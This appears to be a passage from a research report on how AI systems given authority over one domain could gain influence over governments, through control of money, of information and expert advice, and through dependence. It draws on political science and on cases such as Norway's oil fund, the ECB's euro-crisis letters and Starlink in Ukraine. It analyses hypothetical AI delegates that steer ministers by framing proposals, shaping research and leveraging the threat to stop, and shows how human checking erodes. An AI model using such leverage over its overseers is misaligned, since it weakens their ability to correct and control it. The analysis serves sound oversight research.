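People can defer even to a delegate without the ambitions of Clive and Hastings, as the ministers in the freight story did. In *Politics and Markets* (1977), the political scientist Charles Lindblom explained why governments defer to investors in this way. Business owners in a market economy decide how many people have jobs and what gets built. A government can forbid them to do things but cannot order them to invest, so it has to make investment attractive. Because voters blame the government for a slump, officials drop a tax or a safety rule that they expect investors to dislike, sometimes before any investor has heard of it.

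Another political scientist, Carl Friedrich, had earlier called this pattern the rule of anticipated reactions. Lindblom's essay *The Market as Prison* (1982) adds that the punishment requires neither a conspiracy nor a wish to punish. A manufacturer who cancels a factory after reading about a new tax may only have calculated that the factory would no longer be profitable.

The same can happen with an AI that allocates investment. Suppose a housing minister is considering rent control, and the AI forecasts that it would make new flats unprofitable. The minister knows the AI would then move its lending out of housing, so the minister drops the bill. Another system with an equally good record might have forecast almost no effect, and the bill would have gone ahead. The law on rents therefore depends on which system the government installed, even though neither has any goal concerning rents.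 Leakage of this kind requires only that the government care about the delegate's next decision and be able to guess it.

The threat of withheld investment does not always sway governments. David Vogel, a political scientist who criticised Lindblom's view, pointed out in *Fluctuating Fortunes* (1989) that American business lost a series of fights over consumer and environmental law in the late 1960s and early 1970s. Companies could withhold investment then too. Vogel argues that when the economy is doing well, people take prosperity for granted and worry less about frightening business. If that is right, ministers would defer to an AI investor most in a slump, when they would also have the most reason to check its advice.

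A government can order its own investment bank to keep lending, which it can't do with private investors. Lindblom's argument depends on the government lacking that option. The argument applies again if the law makes the bank independent, as many laws do for central banks (whose threats to withhold credit belong under dependence), or if ministers no longer feel able to judge the consequences of overruling it. A single AI that allocates most of a country's credit would also have an advantage that investors as a group lack. When one private lender leaves the housing market, another may see an opening, but if the AI withdraws, there may be no other lender to step in.

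### Norway's oil fund

If control of money always brought influence over whatever money can buy, Norway's central bank, Norges Bank, should be among the most powerful bodies in the country, because it manages the national oil fund. The fund, officially the Government Pension Fund Global, was worth 22,014 billion kroner on 30 September 2026, according to NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026). Jornal Económico's *Noruega* (2026) puts it at 2.3 trillion dollars. The Norwegian Government estimates in a white paper that transfers from the fund will pay for about 27 per cent of the state budget in 2026.

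Yet the bank doesn't run Norway, largely because the law limits its control over the fund. Under Norway's *Act relating to the Government Pension Fund* (2020), the state owns the assets, and the bank must invest them abroad in foreign currency. Money can normally leave the fund only for the state budget, and only when parliament votes for it. The fund cannot hold rights or bring a lawsuit.

The bank also has little room to choose. The finance ministry sets the share of the fund that goes into equities, now 70 per cent, and a benchmark index of thousands of companies and bonds. Parliament endorses the most important decisions. The bank may deviate from the index within limits. The Norwegian Government reported in its 2025 white paper that the index explains more than 99 per cent of the historical fluctuations in the fund's return. According to the 2026 paper, about 97 per cent of the fund's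 value comes from the capital paid in and the return on the index. In the imaginary investment bank, by comparison, the system's preferences could influence a third of the loans.

These percentages measure the bank's effect on returns, not its influence. A shareholder's votes can matter a great deal to a company while barely changing the shareholder's own return. The fund holds shares in more than 7,000 companies in nearly 70 countries, and the dispute over its limits has been about what sort of owner it should be.

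Until November 2025 an independent Council on Ethics recommended which companies the fund should exclude, and the bank's executive board decided. In August 2025 the fund sold its shares in Caterpillar, whose bulldozers were used in the Palestinian territories. The American government publicly expressed concern, as Finance Minister Jens Stoltenberg confirmed in The Irish Times' *Norway suspends $2.1tn oil fund’s ethics rules to avoid selling Big Tech* (2025). Stoltenberg feared that the same reasoning would force the fund to sell its shares in Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet because of their work for the Israeli government. Bloomberg's *Norway Averted $230 Billion Tech Sale With Oil Fund Ethics Pause* (2025) reports that the technology holdings at stake were worth up to $230 billion.

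On 4 November parliament voted 85 to 17 to suspend the exclusions, according to European Pensions' *Norway’s parliament votes to suspend ethical guidelines for GPFG*. Three days later the government appointed a committee to rewrite the rules. The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The Government Follows Up on the Parliament’s Decision Regarding the Ethical Framework* (2025) explains that in the meantime the council could pass on the names of companies it was worried about but could not recommend selling them.

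Parliament was acting on an anticipated reaction, possibly a mistaken one. In Bloomberg's *Norway Big Tech Holdings Weren’t at Risk, Ex-Ethics Adviser Says* (2025), Cecilie Hellestveit, who resigned from the council in protest, says that the technology holdings had never been at risk and that the decision "had no root in reality". If she is right, parliament changed Norwegian policy over the prospect of a sale that nobody had recommended. Lindblom's investors benefit from this kind of anticipation, but the council, as the delegate, did not. Parliament took away most of its narrow job because that job had begun to affect relations with Washington.

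The committee reported on 15 October 2026. NHH's *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026) describes its main proposals. The council would still judge which companies pose an ethical risk, but the bank alone would choose the response and would normally try to influence a company before excluding it. The ban on makers of nuclear weapons would no longer cover companies from allied states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers. If parliament agrees, the bank will have more authority over a question that foreign governments care about.

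The proposals have already caused trouble in domestic politics. *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (Norway's News in English, 2026) reports that the Greens and the Socialist Left oppose investment in nuclear weapons, and that the minority Labour government needs both parties to pass its budget. The government still has to consult the public and make its own proposal. Both white papers warn that outsiders may see the fund as an instrument of Norwegian foreign policy. The bank can't prevent that by following its mandate, because a sale by such a large owner has political effects whatever the motive.

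### Why the money stayed confined in Norway

The East India Company could treat the surplus from Bengal's taxes as its own and spend it on the next campaign. Norges Bank manages a fund that belongs to the Norwegian state, and it has no right to spend the gains. The Company could also raise more revenue by taking more land, whereas the fund grows only through its returns and the money the state pays in from oil and gas. The Company also had the right to arm itself. Even a disloyal manager at Norges Bank would have no legal way to use the fund's shares to pay for an army, and there would be no market in which to buy one.

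Differences in circumstance matter as well as differences in law. Norway was already a settled democracy when it created the fund, and its ministers can contact the bank immediately. The British government was trying to control men half a year away by sea, in a collapsing empire whose emperor could grant them the right to collect a province's taxes. We can't tell from two cases which of these differences mattered most. The right to raise revenue is a good candidate, though, because the revenue paid for the army and let governors-general act before London could refuse them the money.

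A government could copy most of the Norwegian rules for an AI system. It could keep ownership of every asset, take back all profits each year, forbid the system to borrow or tax, and make it follow an index that leaves it little choice. The rule that sends the money abroad is the hardest to copy. Because the money is invested abroad, Norway's manager doesn't decide which Norwegian town gets a factory or which Norwegian newspaper gets a loan, but a system in charge of the national economy would have to make such decisions every day.

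## Information: how an adviser comes to decide

Rules like Norway's can stop a delegate from spending money outside its domain, but they don't affect what it learns inside it. Whoever runs a domain learns facts that people elsewhere need for their decisions, and those people often have to take the delegate's word for them. This information channel gives the delegate influence over those decisions.

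The sociologist Max Weber described the channel in the early twentieth century, when the delegates were civil servants. His *Bureaucracy* (translated 1968) calls a politician in charge of trained officials "a dilettante facing the expert", whether president, parliament or king. An absolute king is in some ways the weakest of them, because he learns about his country only from his officials, while a constitutional king also hears from their critics. Frederick the Great of Prussia issued angry decrees to abolish serfdom, but by Weber's account his officials ignored them as the passing ideas of an amateur.

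Officials add to their advantage by keeping secrets, and Weber thought they naturally preferred a parliament that knew little. An AI system could have the same advantage without hiding anything if it kept forty million laboratory records that no one else had time to read.

Weber did not think that experts always win. Slaves were indispensable to ancient economies and had no power, so being needed isn't enough to give a group power. Officials do badly against private firms, which know their own trade better because mistakes about it cost them money. Rulers found a partial remedy in councils, where they could hear several experts and use them to check one another.

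### What a signature is worth

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) provides a model for working out how often the expert gets their way. It calls the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over the decision "real authority". Real authority is a kind of power, as this report uses the word.

Suppose a government puts an AI system in charge of its national laboratories. The system chooses the experiments, but the energy minister still chooses which technology the country will build to store electricity for the winter. Only two of the many candidates are any good, and the rest would be expensive failures. One of the two is best for the minister. The system has its own favourite, perhaps because of some quirk of its training, and half the time its favourite is also the one that is best for the minister.

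The minister and the system each try to find out what the candidate technologies are like. The minister's staff succeed with probability 0.2, and the system, which ran the experiments, with probability 0.9. If the system succeeds, it recommends its favourite. A minister who knows the facts chooses the best technology regardless, but one who doesn't accepts the recommendation, because guessing would probably lead to a failure and doing nothing would bring no benefit. The system therefore in effect decides whenever it succeeds and the minister's staff fail, which is 0.9 × 0.8 = 72 per cent of the time.

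Oversight may look more effective than this on paper. If the two searches are independent, the system makes 90 recommendations in 100 such decisions, and the minister accepts 81 and rejects 9. But in 72 of the 81, the minister couldn't tell whether the recommendation was right, and in 36 of those the other technology would have been better for the minister. If the government abolished the minister's right to decide and both sides went on learning as much as before, only the 9 rejections would turn out differently. So although the minister signs every decision, this is close to what *Types of Handoff to AIs* calls a handoff of decisions.

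The minister follows the advice only if the two sides' interests overlap enough that following an average recommendation is better than doing nothing, and if the system's favourite is never one of the failures. Aghion and Tirole point out that if it might be, the minister can refuse to sign until the system rules that out with evidence the minister can check. When nobody can check the evidence, a minister who fears a disaster can only trust the system or do nothing.

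In the full model, the minister also chooses how hard to look for the facts. The benefit of looking harder is proportional to 1 − αe, where α is how well the system's favourite suits the minister (0.5 above) and e is the system's chance of knowing the facts. With the numbers above, this factor is 0.55. If training improved the match to 0.9, it would fall to 0.19, so a sensible minister would check much less. If the minister's own chance of knowing the facts then dropped to 0.05, the system would decide 86 per cent of cases, up from 72, but only about 9 per cent of all decisions would go against the minister's interests, down from 36. The minister can therefore lose influence to the system faster while the results improve, which makes it hard to persuade the minister that anything is wrong.

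Overwork and short deadlines also increase the adviser's real authority, because both leave less time for checking. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, shows signs of overwork. The Decoder reports that human review of code has become the new bottleneck there. This means people are still checking the code, but it also gives the company a reason to check less.

Aghion and Tirole argue that a firm can benefit from having managers who are too busy to interfere, because subordinates look harder for good projects when they expect to get their way. This argument is weaker for AI, since a system can be just as thorough when it expects its advice to be rejected. If an AI directed a laboratory, a government could probably check it more closely than a human director without making it less inventive, though the government would have to pay staff to do the checking.

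### When there is only one proposal

Even a minister who knows all the facts can lose control of a decision if someone else writes the proposal. In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) analysed votes in which an official proposes a budget and the public can only accept it or fall back on a default set by law. Oregon school districts held such votes. In the model, the official wants to spend as much as possible.

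Suppose the default is 20 and the deciding voter wants 50. If this voter dislikes overspending as much as underspending by the same amount, 80 is no worse than 20, so the official can win approval for anything up to 80. The limit would be 60 with a default of 40, and 100 with a default of zero. If the default were 50 or more, the official could gain nothing by proposing an increase.

So the worse the default, the more the person who writes the proposal can get. This can make strict control backfire. If spending falls to zero unless the public approves a budget, a parent may vote for an extravagant one to keep the schools open. Romer and Rosenthal warned that, for the same reason, proposals in Congress to review federal programmes from a base of zero might strengthen the agencies.

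Before 1987, the default in many Oregon school districts was zero or very low. From then until 1990, it was at least the previous year's spending. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter* that the change sharply limited officials' ability to use the default as a threat to win large budgets.

An AI system that drafts policy could be in the official's position. Suppose the energy minister wants 50 storage plants and will get only 20 if the cabinet doesn't approve a plan by autumn. The minister asks the laboratory system for a draft, because it did the research, and receives a plan for 80. Romer and Rosenthal assume a single vote and no rival proposals, but the minister can ask for another draft, which should help a lot because an AI can write one in minutes. But if the system replies that a programme of fewer than 75 plants would fail for technical reasons, the minister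 needs to know whether this is true, and Aghion and Tirole's model applies again.

Romer and Rosenthal also assume that everyone knows what they are voting on. Lupia (1992) instead models voters who know the status quo better than the proposal and are unsure what the proposer wants. In this model, putting a proposal on the ballot can be costly, and credible outsiders can endorse a side. Voters can learn from the cost, because somebody who spends a lot on a proposal presumably expects to gain a lot from it. An AI's draft costs almost nothing to produce, so a minister can't learn anything from its cost and has more need of outsiders whose interests are already known.

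### Whose preferences are in the draft

The laboratory system's preference for one technology was assumed, but commercial models do have leanings that affect their advice. In *Behavioural feasible set*, Park (2026), an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, argues that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority even if managers keep the right to sign off. Park adds that the company selling the model sets limits on its recommendations during training. Customers cannot change those limits, even by rewriting their prompts.

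Park tested this with 20 business dilemmas, each with a cautious option and a more commercial one. In one, contamination at a food factory is below the legal limit but rising, and the company can either halt production or continue and monitor it. Park put each dilemma to four models 50 times in neutral terms, then repeated the test with added pressure from shareholders, a financial crisis or competitors. Park counted how often the majority switched from the cautious option to the commercial one.

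A small open model from Meta switched in 67 per cent of cases before it was trained to follow instructions and respect its maker's values, and in 8.8 per cent afterwards. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini switched in 25 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 in 1.7 per cent. The Meta model switched so often before this training partly because it had hardly any initial preference. In the dilemmas that counted, it had chosen caution 58 per cent of the time on average, compared with 92 per cent for the trained version.

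Park measures the required shift with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Moving a model to indifference takes 0.51 units from a 90 per cent preference and 1.61 from a 99 per cent preference. The trained Meta model never switched in the nine dilemmas where the required shift was more than one unit, but switched in four of the other ten.

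Some of this resistance to pressure is welcome. Few people would want a model to change its recommendation about contaminated food because shareholders were impatient. The differences between suppliers are more worrying for a principal. When a decision might harm outsiders, pressure changed GPT's recommendation in seven cases out of nine and Claude's in one. The sample is small, but the difference suggests that replacing one capable adviser with another can change the advice, which is the sign of influence in the freight example.

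In a second experiment, Park asked the two versions of Meta's model to rank the interests of five groups in business decisions. The untrained version put shareholders first in 69 per cent of its answers and customers first in 8 per cent. The trained version put shareholders first in 28 per cent and customers first in 42 per cent. Training hardly evened out the weight given to the five groups, so a company that wanted neutral advice would not have got it from either version.

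Park did not test whether managers follow such advice, and the models were much weaker than the best available in late 2026. The experiments show only that advice can be biased in a way the customer did not choose and may be unable to remove. How much that matters depends on whether the customer can check the advice.

### Why research reaches so far

Research differs from freight because it produces capabilities that other domains use. A vaccine gives a health minister new options, and a better sensor lets an army see more. Whoever directs research therefore affects other people's choices years before anyone drafts a proposal.

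Suppose the laboratory system can afford to develop only one of two equally promising ways to store electricity. One needs a few huge plants on the coast, and the other needs small units in every village. The system chooses the plants. Ten years later, the energy minister has only one proven technology and must use it or accept power cuts. The system gave no advice on energy policy and hid nothing, but it put the minister in the position of Romer and Rosenthal's voter. If another system had preferred the village units, the country might have ended up with a different electricity network and perhaps different local politics.

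Human research councils also have this kind of influence. But there are usually several of them, as well as universities and firms, so if one funder rejects an idea, another may support it. A country that put all its research under a single AI system would lose that protection. Even a system designed only to do research would have this influence, because the influence comes from choosing which questions to pursue.

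Publishing an AI's results reduces the influence it gains by supplying information, but does not eliminate it. A computer can check a formal proof line by line, so a minister need not trust whoever found it, but repeating a vaccine trial takes months. Hardly anyone repeats an experiment that reportedly failed, so a research system's least noticeable influence may be over which ideas other people consider not worth pursuing.

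AI research also affects other domains, because it produces the systems that may later be given authority over them. An AI that helps choose the training data and safety tests for its successor helps shape whatever later runs the railways or the state investment bank. It could pass on a mistake or a preference to domains that no one has yet delegated to AI.

Some of this work has already moved to AI. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports the company's September 2026 estimate that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from under 1 per cent in February. Leading work under supervision does not mean having the final say over it. But Anthropic based the estimate on ratings from its own models, so it relies partly on them to know how much work it has delegated to them.

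Anthropic has also compared Claude's choice of the next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real research sessions. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude matched the human's judgement 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent by April 2026. This rate roughly measures the overlap in Aghion and Tirole's model. As the overlap rises, supervisors gain less from checking each step, including the steps that will shape the next AI model.

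### The physicists and the bomb

The scientists of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, had decisive knowledge, but it did not give them a large say in how the government used the bomb. Physicists had influenced the decision to build it. In 1939 Leo Szilard helped to write the letter, signed by Albert Einstein, that warned President Roosevelt such a bomb might be possible. The following year in Britain, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated, as no politician could have, that it would need far less uranium than most experts had assumed.

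On 1 June 1945, the Interim Committee, which advised Secretary of War Henry Stimson, recommended using the atomic bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Ten days later, seven scientists from the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, led by James Franck, objected in the Franck Report. They expected a surprise attack to set off an arms race and destroy the trust needed to control the weapon internationally. They proposed first demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of the United Nations.

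Szilard, one of the seven, then organised a petition to President Truman. It asked him not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender after learning the terms in detail, and even then to consider his moral responsibilities. Seventy people signed the version dated 17 July. It went up through the project's chain of command, and General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, did not send it to Stimson's office until 1 August. Truman probably never saw it. The order to use the bomb had gone out a week before Groves forwarded the petition, and the first bomb fell on Hiroshima on 6 August.

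After the test in New Mexico on 16 July showed that the bomb worked, the scientists' special knowledge was no longer relevant to the main questions, which were whether Japan would surrender and how the Soviet Union would react. Stimson and the generals thought they understood such things better than the scientists did. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the principal believed it already had the facts.

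Stimson also had other physicists to consult. A panel of Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton reported on 16 June that it could propose no demonstration likely to end the war, and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". The Chicago scientists disagreed among themselves. When their laboratory polled 150 of them in July, 46 per cent wanted a military demonstration in Japan followed by a new chance to surrender, and 26 per cent wanted a demonstration in the United States with Japanese observers. Another 15 per cent wanted the military to use the bomb in whatever way was most effective.

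The scientists who objected had no control over which options reached the president, or when. But better access might not have been enough. In October 1949 Oppenheimer chaired the committee that advised the government on atomic weapons, and all eight members present opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Three months later Truman ordered work on it to go ahead. Other scientists, including Lawrence and Edward Teller, had argued for it, as had the military.

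An AI research system might have some of what the Chicago scientists lacked. If it also briefed ministers, as the Emirati cabinet's advisers do, its advice could reach them without passing through a general. If every ministry used copies of the same model, a second opinion would probably match the first, so a government would have to buy from several suppliers to get anything like the disagreement among the physicists. A general-purpose model could also write about Japanese politics as fluently as about uranium. This would make ministers less confident that they knew better, and so more likely to accept the system's advice on its own field, though it would not cause leakage by itself.

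If the system had no wish to change policy, it would never organise a petition, but its answers could still affect policy. Oppenheimer's panel didn't organise a petition either. The government asked it a partly technical question, whether a demonstration could end the war, and its answer ruled out the main alternative to bombing a city. The answer may not have changed the outcome, since the Interim Committee had already made its recommendation. But ministers would routinely put such questions to an AI research system, and they might have no one like Franck or Szilard to tell them that the answer was open to dispute.

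## Dependence: the threat to stop

The dependence channel lets a delegate that people still need influence even those who ignore its advice and want none of its money, because they have to consider what would happen if it stopped. The Chicago scientists who petitioned Truman in July 1945 could not have influenced him this way, because the bomb already existed. Two years earlier, they might have been able to bargain by threatening to stop work.

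The sociologist Richard Emerson wrote in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962) that A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. B's dependence rises with how much B wants what A provides, and falls if B can get it elsewhere without too much expense or trouble. An army that moves everything by rail depends more on the railway than one with plenty of lorries.

Emerson measures A's power over B by how much of B's resistance A could overcome, whatever B is resisting. If someone depends on a friend for love and respect, the friend may be able to draw them into crime. On this definition, dependence in one domain automatically gives power in others, which seems to settle the second premise in advance. But Emerson also explains why that power often doesn't extend to other domains. A dean can make a professor hand in grades on time because the rest of the faculty supports the demand. If the dean told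 the professor to polish the dean's car, the faculty would support the professor. The freight law would confine the freight system in the same way only if other ministries took the trade minister's side in a dispute over quotas, and they may not if they need trains that week.

Emerson lists four ways to correct an unequal relationship. The weaker party can care less about what the stronger party provides, find another source, give the stronger party more reason to value the relationship, or join forces with others in the same position. A government could try all four on a company that runs its railways. Offering prestige or money is less promising with an AI system, which may care about neither.

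The weaker party can also change its own values so that giving in hurts less, which leaves the inequality in place. A trade minister who has spent five years setting quotas to suit the ports may come to believe the quotas are right. The system would then meet no resistance, and an inspector would find no pressure on the minister.

### What a stoppage would cost

The economist Albert Hirschman linked dependence to the benefits of trade in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). He pointed out, in a passage quoted in Baldwin's *Interdependence and power* (1980), that a country's total gain from trade equals the loss it would suffer if the trade stopped. The economic historian Barry Eichengreen describes Hirschman's "influence effect", by which a dominant state can arrange its trade so that disruptions hurt its partners. Hirschman thought this power could also arise from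 ordinary trade that nobody had planned for political ends.

The threat to stop is a problem for delegation because, if the delegate stopped, the government would lose whatever it had gained by delegating. A freight system that performs badly has little leverage because the government would lose little without it.

The loss from a stoppage can also be much larger than the gain from delegating. Suppose human dispatchers moved 70 trainloads a day, the AI system moves 100, and the dispatchers have since left. If the system stopped, the ministry could move only 20 a day for the 60 days it would take to hire and train a new team. It would lose 4,800 trainloads, while the system's gain over the human dispatchers in 60 days is only 1,800. A reserve crew that could take over after five days and move 70 a day would reduce the loss to 2,050.

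Baldwin defines dependence as how much a party would lose by breaking off a relationship and turning to the best alternative. Saying that a country has "no alternative" to importing oil means that the alternatives cost more than it will pay. Cornering the market in Brussels sprouts would not give anyone much power, because most people can do without them. As with power, Baldwin wants analysts to specify who depends on whom for what. The United States might depend on Saudi Arabia for oil without depending on it in arms negotiations with the Soviet Union.

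Baldwin doubted that power converts easily between domains, but he accepted that dependence in one can be a basis for influence in another. If Japan needed Saudi oil, it might change its position on the Arab-Israeli dispute to please the Saudis, even without a request. An Egyptian threat to stop selling oil to Japan would probably achieve little, since Japan did not depend on Egypt for oil.

Dependence is often mutual. Baldwin retells a story by the writer Norman Angell about two men in a leaking boat far from shore, one rowing and the other bailing. The rower threatens to throw the bailer overboard for not working hard enough, and the bailer replies that the rower would then drown too. An AI system also depends on the government, for electricity and for permission to keep running. But the bailer's reply works only because the rower wants to live. A system that didn't care whether it kept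 running would have nothing to fear from a stoppage, though it might have no reason to cause one.

### Cutting people off from a network

Comparing two parties at a time can understate dependence in a network. If a railway stops running, a ministry that sends only one train a month may still lose deliveries from every one of its suppliers.

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman made a similar argument about states in *Weaponised interdependence* (2019). They explain that global networks for money and information tend to develop hubs with far more connections than other points. A state with authority over a hub can use it to gather information about others, which they call the panopticon effect, or to cut others off, which they call the chokepoint effect. In 2018, for example, the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran that also applied to foreign firms, including some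 that might have no presence in America. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, describes the general condition as one in which an actor can use its network position to gain a bargaining advantage.

But a state that controls a hub also needs domestic institutions through which it can order the hub to cut others off. Banks arrange transfers through a financial messaging network, and according to Farrell and Newman, the United States and its allies can make that network's hubs hand over information and exclude other states. American law also lets the government obtain information from internet companies (the panopticon effect), but the government has no domestic institutions through which it could demand that those companies cut off another country (the chokepoint effect).

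The freight system could use its shipment records to see what everyone is moving, and its control of the signals to stop them moving it. A government could give the system the records without the signals, but then the system could only advise on freight, and the government would still need someone to run the trains.

Earlier writers on interdependence expected such positions to weaken as other hubs developed. Whether that happens depends on how much it costs to build a second hub. Building a second railway, for example, costs far more than making a second map of the first one.

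### Three decisions by the European Central Bank

The European Central Bank (ECB) has a narrow domain, monetary policy for the countries that use the euro, and EU law forbids governments from giving it instructions. During the euro crisis, several governments depended on its decisions about whom to lend to and which bonds to buy.

Ireland's banks were close to collapse in November 2010. The ECB and the national central banks were lending them about €140 billion, around 85 per cent of Irish GDP, according to the ECB's *Irish letters*. Part of this was emergency liquidity assistance, which Ireland's central bank provided but the ECB's Governing Council could restrict. The council authorised more emergency lending on 18 November. The next day, the ECB's president, Jean-Claude Trichet, wrote to Ireland's finance minister, Brian Lenihan, that the council could authorise further lending only if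 the government made four commitments in writing (Trichet 2010).

Ireland had to ask the other euro countries for financial support. It had to promise "decisive actions" on its budget, structural reforms and the restructuring of its banks. It also had to provide the banks with capital, using the support and its own cash reserves, and guarantee repayment of the emergency loans. Trichet asked for a response before markets opened the following week, and Ireland applied for support two days later.

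The BBC's *ECB publishes secret Irish bailout letters* describes this as a threat to cut off emergency funding. When the ECB published the correspondence in 2014, it said that the letter had only explained its conditions. It argued that it had stayed within its remit, because it could lend only to solvent banks with adequate collateral, and EU law forbade it to finance governments. In its press release, the ECB (2014) also denied that the letter had pushed Ireland into the programme, and blamed the scale of the domestic crisis. Lenihan had told the BBC that "the major force of pressure for a bailout came from the ECB". Whelan, in *The ECB’s Secret Letter to Ireland*, reports that Lenihan dated a letter advising him to enter a programme to 12 November, but none of the four letters the ECB published has that date.

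Both accounts can be partly right. Ireland was losing access to the markets and might have needed support within weeks anyway. Almost any lender in the Bank's position would have wanted the guarantee and the capital. The promise of structural reforms is harder to explain as protection for a loan, because it concerned choices that belonged to the Irish parliament.

In August 2011 the Bank moved much further from monetary policy. On 5 August, when interest rates on Italy's debt were rising quickly, Trichet and his designated successor, Mario Draghi, wrote secretly to the Italian prime minister, Silvio Berlusconi. They wanted a balanced budget by 2013, a year earlier than planned. They also asked Italy to raise the retirement age of women in the private sector, change its labour laws and open local public services to competition, according to the BBC's *ECB told Italy to make budget cuts* and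 Business Recorder's *Confidential ECB letter to Italy published in Italian press*. They even specified how Italy should legislate. In the English text that Il diario del lavoro published, they asked for decree-laws, which take effect immediately, and for parliament to approve them before the end of September. They added that a constitutional reform to tighten budget rules "would also be appropriate".

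The letter contained no threat. It did not mention help from the ECB, as MNI (2011) reported when an Italian newspaper obtained it. But Italy needed someone to buy its bonds. On 7 August the ECB (2011) welcomed new measures announced by Italy and Spain and said it would actively use its bond-buying programme, which it described as a way to make its monetary policy work properly. *ECB gave Berlusconi orders on how to run Italy* (Day, 2011) also places the demands before the bond purchases.

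On 13 August Berlusconi's cabinet approved by decree a €65 billion package that brought the balanced budget forward to 2013. The journalist Enrico Marro, in *La lettera della Bce che cambiò l’Italia*, writes that the Bank had in effect dictated the package. But the government did not introduce everything the Bank wanted, and it was also under pressure from the markets to make cuts. The Bank declined to comment when the letter came out.

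Buying bonds was arguably monetary policy, but rewriting Italy's pension and labour laws wasn't. The Bank could reply that its purchases would be wasted if Italy didn't reform, but a central bank could say this about nearly any law that affects growth, so the defence sets no limit on what the bank may ask for.

In Greece the ECB made no demands. In late June 2015 Prime Minister Alexis Tsipras called a referendum on the terms Greece's creditors were offering, while Greeks were taking their savings out of the banks. On 28 June the ECB announced that it would keep emergency lending at its level of two days earlier (*ELA to Greek banks maintained at its current level*, 2015). This was not a cut (DW, *ECB maintains funding for Greek banks*, 2015), but the banks needed more money each day, and without it they had to close the next morning. The government limited cash withdrawals to €60 a day.

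On 5 July, 61 per cent of voters rejected the terms. The next day the Bank kept the cap and changed the discounts it applied to the banks' collateral. The ECB's *ELA to Greek banks maintained* (2015) explains that the Bank could permit emergency lending only against sufficient collateral, and that the Greek state's finances affected the collateral's value. On 13 July Tsipras accepted a new programme with strict terms, and three days later the Bank raised the cap.

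This was the most technical of the Bank's decisions and may have put the most pressure on a government. The Bank had no neutral option, because more lending would have helped Tsipras through the referendum and less would have brought the banks down before it. Collateral rules limited the choice, but someone still had to judge how much Greek assets were worth during a political crisis. A council more sympathetic to Tsipras might have valued them more generously.

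### Where Starlink worked

An army that loses its communications during an attack may lose the battle, so whoever provides them has leverage over military decisions. SpaceX switched on Starlink, its satellite internet service, in Ukraine days after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. The Ukrainian army soon relied on it to contact its units and operate drones. Ukraine had not formally delegated authority to SpaceX, but as the supplier, the company decided where the network worked.

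Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023) said that Musk, who runs SpaceX, had ordered engineers to switch off Starlink coverage near Crimea in September 2022 as Ukrainian sea drones approached the Russian fleet. Musk replied that coverage had never been active there. He said he had refused an emergency request to extend it to Sevastopol, and that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. Isaacson then corrected his account. Musk later added that American sanctions barred SpaceX from providing service in Crimea without the US government's permission.

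In July 2025, Reuters reported a different incident, citing three people familiar with the order. It said that Musk had told staff to cut coverage in parts of southern Ukraine, including the Kherson region, during a Ukrainian counter-offensive in late September 2022. The report said at least a hundred terminals lost service. SpaceX called it inaccurate.

SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, acknowledged in February 2023 that the company had taken steps to stop Ukraine from using Starlink to control drones. She said the company had never meant the service to be used as a weapon.

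Even the version of events that SpaceX accepts is evidence of leakage. Musk refused to support an attack because he feared it would escalate the war, which is a military and diplomatic judgement. If sanctions ruled out service in Crimea, another company might have had to refuse too, and some of the responsibility would lie with Washington. The restriction on drones is clearer evidence, since a company with a different view of the war could have allowed their use.

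Governments can also use a supplier's position for their own purposes, as Farrell and Newman would expect. In February 2025 Reuters reported that American negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting off Ukraine's access to Starlink if it did not agree to a minerals deal. Musk said the report was false. The next month he wrote that Ukraine's front line would collapse if he turned Starlink off, but that he would never do so. Ukraine had no way to enforce that promise, even if it was sincere. Poland, which was paying for many of the terminals, said it would look for other suppliers if SpaceX proved unreliable. Finding another source is Emerson's remedy, but no other network was ready to replace Starlink at that scale.

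### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The American government has treated the maker of an AI model as a similar danger. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

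According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the appeals court majority accepted the government's argument in September that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had reached the opposite result on a parallel designation under a different law, finding that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for its speech. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

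The two courts were considering different laws, and the government could have had both a genuine worry about dependence and an unlawful motive. The worry also applies to companies other than Anthropic. Any company that trains and updates its models can influence them, whatever its views on surveillance. A supplier that accepted every military use would have the same ability and might give less warning before using it.

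The Pentagon could exclude Anthropic partly because other American companies sell comparable models. A government whose trains, hospitals and payments all ran on one company's model would find it much harder to exclude that company. Baldwin quotes Rousseau's remark that if one people could not do without another, the situation would be hard for the dependent people and "very dangerous" for the other. Rousseau thought any sensible nation in the latter position would quickly help its neighbour become less dependent.

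### Can leverage be used more than once?

Economists who study monopolies object that a party that already charges as much as its customers will pay has no leverage left for anything else.

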